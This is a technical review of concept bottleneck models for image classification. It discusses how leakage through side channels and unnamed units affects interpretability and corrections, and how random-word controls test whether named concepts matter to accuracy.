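Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, partly because it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. The full list of 112 bird concepts is an exception. Having a language model write the list has not solved the problem, since models built on these lists still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

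A builder who won't accept lower accuracy can let the concept scores leak, meaning they carry information beyond the concepts they name, or can add separate capacity for that information. Separate capacity might keep the extra information out of the "white belly" score, but it also lets the label predictor rely on something other than the named concepts. Correcting a concept score might then leave the predicted label unchanged or make the prediction worse.

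### Where the extra information goes

A hybrid model adds unnamed units to the concept layer. Concept labels train the named scores, the task loss alone trains the unnamed units, and the label predictor receives both. A residual side channel instead bypasses the concept layer, as in the hybrid version of post-hoc CBM, which links image features directly to the answer. In both designs, overwriting a concept score normally leaves the extra information unchanged.

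Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra information inside each concept. Their model computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and predicts the concept score p from the pair. The label predictor then receives a mixture of the two:

p × (vector for "present") + (1 − p) × (vector for "absent")

Suppose the score for "white belly" is 0.1, the "present" vector is (2, 1) and the "absent" vector is (0, 3). The mixture is (0.2, 2.8). A person who can see the white belly changes the score to 1, and the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. (Real models use longer vectors, often of 16 numbers.)

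The network computes both vectors separately for each photograph, so the "present" vector for a blue jay can differ from the one for another white-bellied bird. In the bird model, the vectors for "has white wings" tended to cluster by species. A correction therefore swaps one vector containing information about the image for another, whereas changing an ordinary score from 0.7 to 1 erases any information the 0.7 held.

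The training procedure also prepares the model for corrections. Each time it processes a concept, it has a one-in-four chance of replacing the predicted score with the true value. When it does, the task loss adjusts only the vector that matches the true value. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models trained this way gained much more from corrections than embedding models trained without these replacements. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) extends this idea with a training loss that rewards accuracy after a small number of corrections.

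On photographs of celebrities, with six named concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Hybrid models of the same size were also accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set some concepts to the wrong value on purpose. The embedding model withstood a few such errors better than ordinary concept bottlenecks did, which they attribute to information about the answer in the vectors for the wrong values. A user's careless mistakes therefore do less harm. But if the model can still give the right answer when a concept is set incorrectly for a bird, its answer can't depend only on the named values.

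Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the unnamed units separate but let corrections reach them. Their model treats the concept logits and the unnamed logits as draws from one joint normal distribution, and estimates for each image how they vary together. When a person corrects one concept, each unnamed logit shifts on average by

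(its covariance with the concept logit ÷ the concept logit's variance) × the size of the correction

If a concept logit has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with an unnamed logit, a correction that raises the concept logit by 3 raises the unnamed one by 1.5. If the two are uncorrelated, the unnamed logit does not change. On a version of the bird dataset with only 22 concepts, this model reached 68.2% accuracy with 20 unnamed units, compared with 47.9% for hard concepts alone.

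### Measuring reliance on the side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) fits all these designs into one scheme. One part of the model predicts concepts, another predicts the contents of a side channel, and a label predictor combines them. In an embedding model, the two vectors per concept count as the side channel.

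To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra replace its contents with the same value for every input, such as the average over the training data. The image can then affect the answer only through the concept scores. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose answer stays the same after this replacement. By the statistical bound they use, a score from 1,000 test inputs lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

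They tested several designs on celebrity photographs and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, meaning that many of their answers changed. This happened even in the addition task, where the concepts identify the digits and therefore determine the sum.

A linear label predictor can make the problem worse. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two concepts can express the rule. But if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", a linear predictor only has to add them. A builder who chooses a linear predictor because people can read its weights may therefore push the model towards information that nobody can read. In the addition task, models with more flexible label predictors did not need the side channel for this reason, but they used it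 too.

Debot and Marra also use the measure in training, penalizing the difference between a model's answers with and without the side channel. In a linear model that judged whether a celebrity was young, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units when the model was trained without the penalty. With the penalty, concepts such as "gray hair" took their place. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections.

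The score may be unfair to models trained without the penalty. Their label predictor may never have received the side channel's average contents in training, so some answers may change because the input is unfamiliar. Models trained with the penalty learn their replacement value, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. A high score also shows only that the answer depends on the concept scores, which could still carry more information than their names describe. Debot and Marra used hard concepts to limit that problem.

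### The case for benign leakage

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. If the concepts leave out something the task needs, an accurate model has to get it from the image some other way. The paper counts unnamed units, side channels and extra information in the scores as leakage, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

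The condition of sufficiency concerns the unnamed part of the layer, R, which must hold the information about the answer that the image contains and the named concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation concerns each concept's own component, the part a correction overwrites. Given the rest of the layer, that component should add about as much information about the answer as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

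The four species with one beak concept show how the conditions differ. Beak shape supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify a species, and belly colour supplies the other. If one unnamed unit encodes belly colour, the layer is sufficient because it holds both bits. The beak information is also localised, because the beak score adds 1 bit to what the unit reveals. If the unnamed part instead encodes the species itself, the layer is still sufficient, but the beak score adds nothing. A label predictor could then ignore the beak score and lose no accuracy, and in that case correcting the score would have no effect.

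Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss to joint training to encourage benign leakage. The model predicts the label once from its own concept scores and once with every concept set to its true value, and training penalizes errors in both predictions. Independent training, in which the label predictor learns only from true concepts, is the extreme case where the second loss outweighs everything else.

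The link to sufficiency takes one line of algebra. With all concepts corrected, the lowest average loss the label predictor can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. Lowering the loss therefore means raising I(Y; R | C), the information about the label that the unnamed part, R, adds to the concepts. This result assumes that corrections don't change R and that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum loss.

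The loss does not target localisation directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend towards the simplest solution that works. If the true beak shape always appears in the same place, using it there is simpler than detecting the beak again and storing the result among the unnamed units.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on a bird dataset cut down to 22 concepts, drawn from a random quarter of the original groups, such as wing colour. Without the new loss, some leaky models still responded well to corrections, including hybrid models with few unnamed units and embedding models trained with random corrections. The leaky models that barely responded were jointly trained models that pass on logits, embedding models trained without random corrections, and hybrid models with 500 unnamed units. With all 112 concepts, these same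 designs did respond, though less than an independently trained model, so the missing concepts seem to be part of the cause.

Adding the loss made all of them responsive. Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. With 500 unnamed units, correcting more concepts raised accuracy steeply when the model was trained with the loss, but left it almost unchanged otherwise.

Having a separate place for the extra information also matters. On an animal dataset with only nine concepts, the loss helped even jointly trained models that pass on a single score per concept. Before any correction, these models were more accurate than independently trained ones. But their accuracy fell as corrections began, because each correction overwrote extra information leaked through the score.

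The hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and the new loss reached 73.3% accuracy on the bird dataset with 22 concepts. An independently trained model with no unnamed units, Espinosa Zarlenga's example of a model with minimal leakage, reached 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with an average AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid model and 93.90% for the independent one.

Espinosa Zarlenga then took the five largest label-predictor weights for each species in two models and counted how many belonged to the same concepts. The hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five on average, although the hybrid model had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that people who consider the independent model interpretable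 should consider the hybrid one interpretable too.

Missing concepts account for only part of the accuracy gap. Marcou and colleagues built a 22-concept bird dataset by the same procedure and trained a linear classifier on the true concept labels, which identified the species correctly 84.9% of the time. A model restricted to these concepts could therefore do far better than 47.6% if it detected them reliably, so much of the shortfall must come from errors in the predicted concepts. The voted labels make these errors more likely because they mark features that a photograph may not show. The unnamed units seem to compensate for these errors as well as for missing concepts. When they do, the model can identify the right species even if its scores for the named concepts match a different bird.

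### What a successful correction proves

Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to corrections as a test of whether it uses its concepts properly. This response is a good test of whether the model's answer depends on a concept at all.

But a person who reads an explanation wants to know whether the listed scores produced this answer. The blue jay's half-hidden belly led the model to answer "indigo bunting", with totals of 3.5 for the jay and 4.4 for the bunting. If unnamed units add 2 points to the jay and none to the bunting, the model answers "blue jay", with 5.5 against 4.4, but the named contributions alone still total more for the bunting.

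This model responds to corrections exactly as before. Raising the belly score by 3 adds 3 points to the jay and takes 2.4 from the bunting, whatever the unnamed units contribute. In any linear label predictor, a correction shifts each total by the weight times the change in the score, so we can't tell from the size of that shift how much of the original answer came from elsewhere. Debot and Marra point out more generally that a model can rely heavily on its concepts, and so respond well to corrections, while its side channel also carries a great deal of information about the task.

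The overlap of weights does not show how much the unnamed units contribute either, because it covers only the five largest weights. Suppose five concepts each add 2 points to a species' score, 10 in total, while 500 unnamed units each add 0.05. Together the units add 25 points, but none of them appears in the top five. The unnamed activations also have no fixed range, so a unit with a small weight can still add a lot to the score.

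Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments suggests that corrections reveal even less about an uncorrected score. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts, assigned each of 22 units in its second-to-last layer to a concept, and set those units to the true concept values when computing the new loss. The trained network responded to corrections. Its uncorrected activations in those units had an average AUC of 80.8% for the assigned concepts, well above the 50% expected by chance but far below the hybrid model's 93.65%.

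Espinosa Zarlenga presents this as a sign of how strongly the loss encourages localisation, and some alignment emerged without a concept loss. But the label predictor had learned how to respond when someone supplies the true value, which it can learn even when the unit's own value predicts the concept poorly. A successful correction therefore tests the meaning of the value a person enters, not of the value it replaces, which has to be checked separately.

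### Can anyone reconstruct the decision?

Critics of leakage, including Havasi and colleagues, Almudévar and colleagues, and Parisini and colleagues, object that a person can't reconstruct a model's reasoning from its concept scores if the label predictor also uses other information. Some also see a safety risk, because leaked information can stop corrections from working when the data change and can help a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts these concerns as legitimate but considers such shortcuts a problem of neural networks in general.

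On reconstruction, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. Partial explanations are still useful, and human experts often give them too. If two models can each explain only part of the task, Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer the less accurate one.

This reply confuses explaining why the bird is a blue jay with explaining why the model answered "blue jay". An incomplete list of concepts can't do the first, because it lacks some of the facts that distinguish a jay, but it can still do the second. If a label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts and uses visible weights, anyone can recompute all its answers, including the wrong ones. Nobody can do that from the named scores if the model also uses 500 unnamed units. The critics are right about explaining the model's decision, and Espinosa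 Zarlenga is right that keeping decisions explainable in this way reduces accuracy when the list is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested unless someone defines the term. One testable definition is reconstruction, meaning how often people can work out the model's answer from the named scores and their weights. The Sidechannel Independence Score is close to an automatic version of this test. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it, or anything similar, for the model with 500 unnamed units, so the experiments don't show how many of its answers the 22 concepts could account for.

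The kind of explanation needed depends on the use. Unnamed units that respond well to corrections are little problem for a birdwatcher who wants a good guess and the chance to add a detail the camera missed. But an auditor who must establish why a model rejected someone's application needs an explanation of the decision itself.

### When a correct correction makes things worse

The new loss has a limitation even for the birdwatcher. It trains the model for the case where every concept is correct, but people usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, examines what happens when only some concepts have been corrected.

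They first prove that localisation and near-perfect sufficiency don't guarantee that correcting a concept to its true value helps. In a version of their example, the answer is c + 3u, where the named concept c and the missing factor u are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts c wrongly 10% of the time, and its unnamed unit records whether the predicted c differs from u. The label predictor can recover u by comparing the unit with the predicted c, even when that prediction is wrong.

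Suppose c is 1 and u is 0, so the answer should be 1, but the model predicts c as 0. The unnamed unit is 0 because the predicted c and u agree. From these two values, the label predictor correctly treats u as 0 and outputs 0.1, which is slightly above 0 to allow for how often the predicted c is wrong. A person then changes c to 1, its true value, but the unnamed unit stays at 0. Since that 0 still indicates agreement, the label predictor now treats u as 1 and outputs 3.9. Over all cases, correcting c raises the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.91, and this harm grows without limit as u is given more weight.

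Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions can't guarantee a good response, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The example shows that the response can be very bad even when the label predictor is optimal for uncorrected inputs. Training with all concepts corrected would discourage this particular arrangement, because recording u directly in the unit would then work better.

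To test the loss itself, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They call a state harmful if the average task loss is higher than it was before any correction. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. Concept sets that left more of the task unexplained led to more harm.

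During training, their remedy corrects a random number of concepts, then one more, and adds any increase in the task loss as a penalty. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so training can't reduce it by distorting the concepts. Combined with the earlier loss, it cut the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% with or without either loss.

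These percentages count any increase, even a tiny one. The largest increase along an order averaged only 0.0054 under the earlier loss and 0.0004 with the penalty added. Such changes in average loss would rarely alter an answer, though the harm to individual photographs can be larger than the average. The concept scores also became slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with the earlier loss, and 0.146 with both.

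### Whether corrections help people decide

All these experiments simulate human corrections by copying true values from a dataset. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people, after exclusions, in two studies. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails, and "white throat" and "striped chest" for the sparrows.

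Each participant judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group had no help, another saw only the model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the concepts the model had detected. The fourth could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

| Participants' accuracy | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and concepts they could change |
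|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the differences between the three were not significant. With sparrows, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than those with no help, while people who saw only the answer did not. But the difference between seeing only the answer and seeing the concepts too was not significant. The best groups scored 83%, and accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 80%.

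People mostly used the corrections as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where judging a concept such as "operational tone" is more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. Participants were 88% accurate on the sparrow photographs where they changed something and 79% accurate on the rest. There was no such difference with emails. Since people chose when to intervene, the sparrow result may partly reflect which photographs had an obvious error to fix.

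About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that corrections themselves help, because it compares people who chose to make corrections with an unselected group that includes less motivated people. Bogani and colleagues think selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails, but motivation might matter more with unfamiliar birds.

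The researchers also excluded 209 of the sparrow study's 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group with no help. They assigned the first 400 recruits at random, then assigned the last 151 to whichever groups needed more people. The results were the same for the first 400 alone.

Some of the errors that participants corrected may also have come from renamed concepts, with the model detecting what it had learned to detect. The labels that trained the sparrow model's concept layer include "buff nape", "solid belly" and "brown crown". Participants saw none of these, and their list instead had "warm-colored eyebrow", "plain sides" and "crested head". The researchers had renamed some concepts to make them clearer, but "crested head" does not mean the same thing as "brown crown".

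Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts, and use the controls. They chose photographs in which all six features were visible and tested only choices between two classes. Their models were independently trained and had no side channel. A person correcting a hybrid model would see the same kind of list of concepts, but not how much the unnamed units had contributed to the answer. The study did not test whether people make good decisions without that information.

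## Testing whether the words matter

A label predictor can use any information in the concept scores, whether or not it matches the concepts' names. To find out how much the names contribute to accuracy, a tester can replace every concept phrase with an irrelevant one, rebuild the model in the same way, and compare the two accuracies. If "bird pizza" works as well as "white belly", the model's accuracy is not evidence that it recognises birds by their bellies.

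### From random words to Roman law

Yan and colleagues ran this control on the bird photographs in 2023. They made phrases by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary, scored every image against them with CLIP, and trained a linear label predictor on the scores. With 512 phrases, the predictor was as accurate using random phrases as it was using phrases GPT-3 wrote about birds. With 256 random phrases it was still nearly as accurate, but with 64 its accuracy dropped sharply.

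They also tried phrases that were relevant but nearly identical, made of one to three random colours followed by "wings". These did better than random words in small numbers but worse in large numbers, because the scores for "red wings" and "yellow wings" overlap so much. Variety therefore seems to matter more than relevance when the list is long.

Tapli and colleagues repeated the control in 2026 on 100 of ImageNet's classes. One of their lists held words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and another held 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "ukwnyhilecetox". Models with a linear concept layer and a linear label predictor exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, and changing the list made almost no difference. A list of sensible phrases could therefore reach the same accuracy without the model relying on their meaning, even though the phrases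 would look like an explanation.

### Why meaningless scores can be enough

Suppose a backbone describes each image by two numbers, a and b, and the right answer depends on 3a + b. The builder adds two meaningless concepts, and their scores happen to measure a + b and a − b. The label predictor can still compute what it needs:

2 × (a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b

For an image with a = 2 and b = 1, the scores are 3 and 1, and the predictor gets 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the same as 3 × 2 + 1. Training finds these weights from the class labels alone. Almost any other pair of combinations would work too, as long as one is not a multiple of the other.

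With only one meaningless concept, the predictor can recover part of the answer. Suppose a and b vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Then 3a + b has a variance of 10, which is also the average squared error of a model that always predicts the mean. Given only a + b, the best prediction is 2 × (a + b), and the error falls to 2. Given only a − b, the best prediction is a − b, and the error is 8. The average of these two errors is 5, half the error without any concept.

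Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take a backbone with d features and a concept layer of k concepts whose weights come from a normal distribution, with no training at all. They then ask how closely a linear label predictor on those scores can reproduce a linear classifier built directly on the features. When k is less than d, the expected squared error is at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

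and once k reaches d, the error is zero. Here w is the list of weights in the classifier being reproduced, and λ_max is the largest variance that the features have in any direction. In the example, λ_max is 1, ‖w‖² is 3² + 1² = 10, and one concept out of a possible two gives a bound of 5.

The proof depends on how much of w the random concepts cover. A label predictor can reproduce any combination of the k concept directions, but not the part of w at right angles to all of them. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, and the predictor loses the remaining 1 − k/d.

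The CLIP encoder that Yan and colleagues used has 512 features, so their 512 random phrases are about as many as the theorem requires for no loss. They had suggested a similar reason, that CLIP places random phrases at nearly right angles to one another. The 2,500 random strings in the later experiment also outnumber the 2,048 features of its backbone.

### Fewer concepts than features

Random phrases often do well long before their number reaches d. In *Concept Flow Models*, a classifier using 60 random dictionary phrases identified 89.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. LaBo reached 90.9% with 60 phrases written for the task, and a linear classifier on all 512 CLIP features reached 94.6%. Using 60 concepts out of 512 lowers the theorem's bound by only 12%.

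One reason is that the bound applies to errors in the class totals, not to wrong answers. The answer stays correct as long as the right class has the highest total, and with only ten classes to separate, the totals can be quite inaccurate before that changes.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. A backbone may output hundreds of numbers per image, but those numbers do not vary freely. Suppose it outputs three, and the third always equals the sum of the other two. Every image's features then lie in a plane, and two random scores are enough to work out all three numbers. More generally, if the features lie in an m-dimensional flat space, m random scores determine them exactly. The paper gives an explicit label predictor that rebuilds the features from the scores and then applies the original classifier.

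Real features more plausibly lie near a curved surface than in a flat space. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result about random projections, which says that the number of scores needed to preserve distances on the surface grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. More strongly curved surfaces need more scores. Undoing the projection may then require a nonlinear label predictor. The argument assumes that features lie near such a surface. Earlier studies support this for common image datasets, but it need not hold for all data.

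Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a CLIP backbone. They drew concept directions at random, froze them, and trained only a linear label predictor with a sparsity penalty. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. They also trained a separate decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added scores. This supports the explanation that the scores preserved the features.

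Schmalwasser and colleagues then compared the random directions with real concept sets of the same size. The comparisons included a post-hoc CBM with concepts from Broden (a collection of images with detailed labels), and Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with phrases from ConceptNet and a GPT model. The real concepts did only slightly better than the random directions. They found the same pattern on the birds, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of coloured shapes.

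### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

If meaningless concepts produce high accuracy only because there are many of them, accuracy should fall when their number is limited. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor. They train with a strong sparsity penalty, relax it step by step until the model is near the target NEC, and delete the smallest remaining weights to reach it exactly.

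Several methods were compared with a random, untrained concept layer at an NEC of 5. The models in the first four columns use CLIP's image features, and those in the last column use a network trained to classify the same birds.

| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, bird-trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
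| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, all three methods beat the random layer, in some cases by a wide margin. LM4CV, which the table omits, did worse than the random layer on all four datasets and scored only 3.6% on birds. Its label predictor connects every class to every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it could use only five phrases for all 200 species.

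The random layer is still far better than guessing, which would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.5% on birds. With the bird-trained backbone, it beats Label-free CBM by 15 points. That backbone has already learned to separate the species, so photographs of one species probably have similar features, and a few arbitrary measurements can be enough to recognise them. The random layer also had 512 scores to choose from, against about 210 in Label-free CBM, many of them for related phrases. So the result doesn't show that the phrases are worse than noise, only that 53.5% accuracy on birds is no evidence that they matter.

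A low NEC can still allow meaningless concepts in other ways too. It limits how many scores have a weight for each class, but not how much information each score carries. Training also chooses from hundreds or thousands of candidate scores and picks the five that happen to separate a class best. And a decision compares the totals for all the classes, so with five weights for each of 200 species, it can depend on 1,000 weights. M-CBM, for example, still uses 253 of its 278 bird concepts at an NEC of 5.

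### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis and colleagues raise a different objection, that NEC limits how many concepts a model can use when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. But photographs of a single class can look very different. ImageNet's pineapples, for instance, include peeled fruit and plants in a field, which require different concepts.

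Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), was used in the earlier comparison of M-CBM with older methods. It counts only the concepts needed to make up 95% of the contributions to a class. At 100%, NCC would equal NEC unless a score were exactly zero, which is unlikely. On skin lesions, M-CBM was 69.4% accurate at an NEC of 5, using 29 concepts in all, and 72.8% accurate at an NCC of 5, using 47. On birds and ImageNet, the choice of measure changed its accuracy by about one point.

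The limit has to be tight to reveal much. On birds, M-CBM's lead over Label-free CBM is almost 16 points at an NCC of 5. When De Santis and colleagues average over six limits from 5 to 30, the lead shrinks to about three points (74.2% against 71.1%).

Their random-word control supports the same conclusion. With three to five contributing concepts, M-CBM's real concepts identified birds more accurately than random words put through the same process. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Whether the method passes the control therefore depends on the limit on contributing concepts, and accuracy with 20 or 30 is weak evidence that the words matter. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even a tight limit does not eliminate leakage, since models built on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

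### Splitting the decision over a tree

*Concept Flow Models* goes beyond counting concepts and arranges the classes in a tree, with a separate short list of concepts for each branching point. To recognise a cat, the model might first separate animals from vehicles, then domesticated animals from other animals, and finally the cat from a dog or a horse. An ordinary flat model explained one cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree assigns such concepts to the vehicle branch, where they have little influence on how the model tells one animal from another.

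The paper argues that random phrases are less useful in a tree because each branching point needs enough of them to solve its own problem. A tree with four branching points should therefore need about four times as many phrases as a flat model. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases gave about 90% accuracy in the flat model and 75% when divided among the branching points of such a tree. When every branching point had as many random phrases as the whole flat model, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's.

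| Accuracy | Flat, random words | Flat, real phrases (LaBo) | Tree, random words | Tree, real phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Birds | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

For each comparison, the paper divides the gain from using real phrases by the accuracy with random words. On CIFAR-10, the result is 1.9% for the flat model and 19.8% for the tree. The tree's figure is higher mostly because its accuracy with random words is lower, since real phrases do about equally well in both models. The tree is intended to have this effect, but it still identifies 47% of birds with random words.

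Some of the gain may come from selection rather than meaning, because the tree's real phrases were selected using the class labels. In a separate test, phrases were instead chosen at random from the same pool of relevant phrases. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.3% to 81.3%, not far above the 76.5% for random words. On birds it fell from 65.8% to 57.5%, about halfway to the 47.1% for random words. If the random words did not go through the same selection, some of the apparent benefit of relevance is due to selection. A fairer control would select words in the same way from a large pool of random ones.

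The flat bird results also conflict with those of Yan and colleagues, who found that 256 random phrases nearly matched GPT-3's. Here, 400 random phrases fall 13 points short of LaBo, with the same version of CLIP. The two studies generated their phrases and trained their label predictors differently, which may explain the difference. A training run can fail to extract necessary information that the scores contain, so a weak result for random phrases may partly reflect how the experimenter trained the predictor.

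### A non-linear concept encoder

The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues applies to linear concept layers. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, which Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem. CBM-Suite, their set of methods for building and testing concept bottleneck models, therefore uses a non-linear concept encoder. The encoder learns to reproduce the similarity that SAIL, an image-and-text model comparable to CLIP, assigns to each pair of image and phrase.

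The choice of phrases then made a large difference. On the 100 ImageNet classes, replacing GPT-3's phrases with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, while the linear version's accuracy barely changed. Results with random strings also varied more across ten training runs.

The non-linear encoder lowers accuracy with real phrases too. Accuracy with them was 88.0% for a linear encoder and 82.3% for a non-linear one, compared with 91.3% for a classifier without concepts. Tapli and colleagues raised the non-linear model's accuracy to about 85.5% through distillation, which trains the label predictor to imitate that classifier's answers as well as to match the true labels.

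A drop of 25 points from there leaves roughly 60% accuracy with random strings, where guessing would give 1%, so the scores evidently still carry a lot of information. If the encoder learned its task perfectly, each score would be the similarity between SAIL's embedding of the image and its embedding of a string such as "ukwnyhilecetox". Each score would then be another arbitrary measurement of the image embedding, which is very informative. With 2,500 such measurements, a linear label predictor could in principle recover much of that embedding.

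The 25-point drop therefore probably comes from obstacles that might not arise in another experiment. The encoder may reproduce similarities to nonsense strings poorly, or those similarities may vary too little between strings. Distillation could also lead the label predictor to use whatever information remains, because it rewards agreement with a classifier that uses no concepts. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

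The entropy test in CBM-Suite measures whether a few phrases stand out for each image. It requires no training, but whether it catches irrelevant phrases depends on the model that supplies the similarities. With SAIL, human-written bird attributes scored 4.31 on the bird photographs and Roman law terms scored 4.49, where lower is better. With CLIP, the Roman law terms scored better, at 4.42 against 4.46 for the bird attributes, so a builder who uses CLIP can't rely on this test to replace the random-word control.

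### When the labels give away the class

VLG-CBM beats the random layer on every dataset in the comparison at an NEC of 5. But the random layer is untrained and uses no concept labels, so this control cannot detect a problem in how a method labels its images. De Santis and colleagues tested the labelling step by putting random words through VLG-CBM's whole procedure.

They replaced each phrase with the word "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the object detector more likely to mark something in a bird photograph. They kept the number of phrases and their assignment to classes unchanged and ran VLG-CBM's official code. The resulting model had only about 1.5 contributing concepts but came close to the unrestricted classifier's 76.7% accuracy.

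This works because VLG-CBM searches each photograph only for the phrases on its own class's list. Suppose "bird pizza" is only on the blue jay's list. The detector searches for it in photographs of blue jays and often draws a box because the phrase contains the word "bird". Every photograph of another species is labelled "absent" without a search. The label "bird pizza" therefore marks only blue jays, though it may miss some. A concept layer trained on such labels learns to recognise blue jays, and the label predictor can name the species from that score alone.

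Limiting the number of concepts cannot fix this, because the model needs only one concept per species. Thresholding the scores would not help much either, since a yes for "bird pizza" already identifies the bird. Concept accuracy would not reveal the problem if the evaluation labels came from the same procedure, because the model would predict those labels correctly.

A model can use the same shortcut with real phrases, so VLG-CBM's 75.8% accuracy at an NEC of 5 is weak evidence that it recognises the features it names.

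The modified VLG-CBM removes the shortcut by having the detector search every photograph for every phrase. Accuracy then dropped substantially for both real and random phrases, but rose again as De Santis and colleagues allowed more concepts per decision. Real phrases did slightly better than random ones when few concepts were allowed. The researchers did not search all of ImageNet this way because it would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor. With random words, M-CBM performed about as well as the modified VLG-CBM.

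A random-word control should replace the phrases before any step that uses them and repeat every later step, including labelling, filtering and selection. Otherwise, it can miss class information that those steps add.

### What passing or failing proves

A model fails the control when random words give about the same accuracy as its real phrases. Its accuracy is then no evidence that it uses the concepts it names, though the names may still be correct. In the two-number example, suppose a measures whether a bird has a white belly and b whether it has a black bill. A model with those two concepts has correct names but still fails the control, because the meaningless scores a + b and a − b can produce the same answers.

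A model passes when its real phrases do clearly better than random ones under the same conditions. The phrases must then have affected what information reached the label predictor or how easily it could use it. But they could have helped for the wrong reason. For example, LaBo's phrase "closely related to the goldfinch" would probably identify goldfinches better than "pizza" would, because it nearly names the class.

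Passing the test also doesn't show that each name belongs to the right score. If someone swaps the names "white belly" and "black bill" in a finished model that passes, without changing its weights, its accuracy and its lead over random words stay the same. But a person who reads "white belly" now sees the score for the bill. Discovering the swap would require comparing the scores with the birds.

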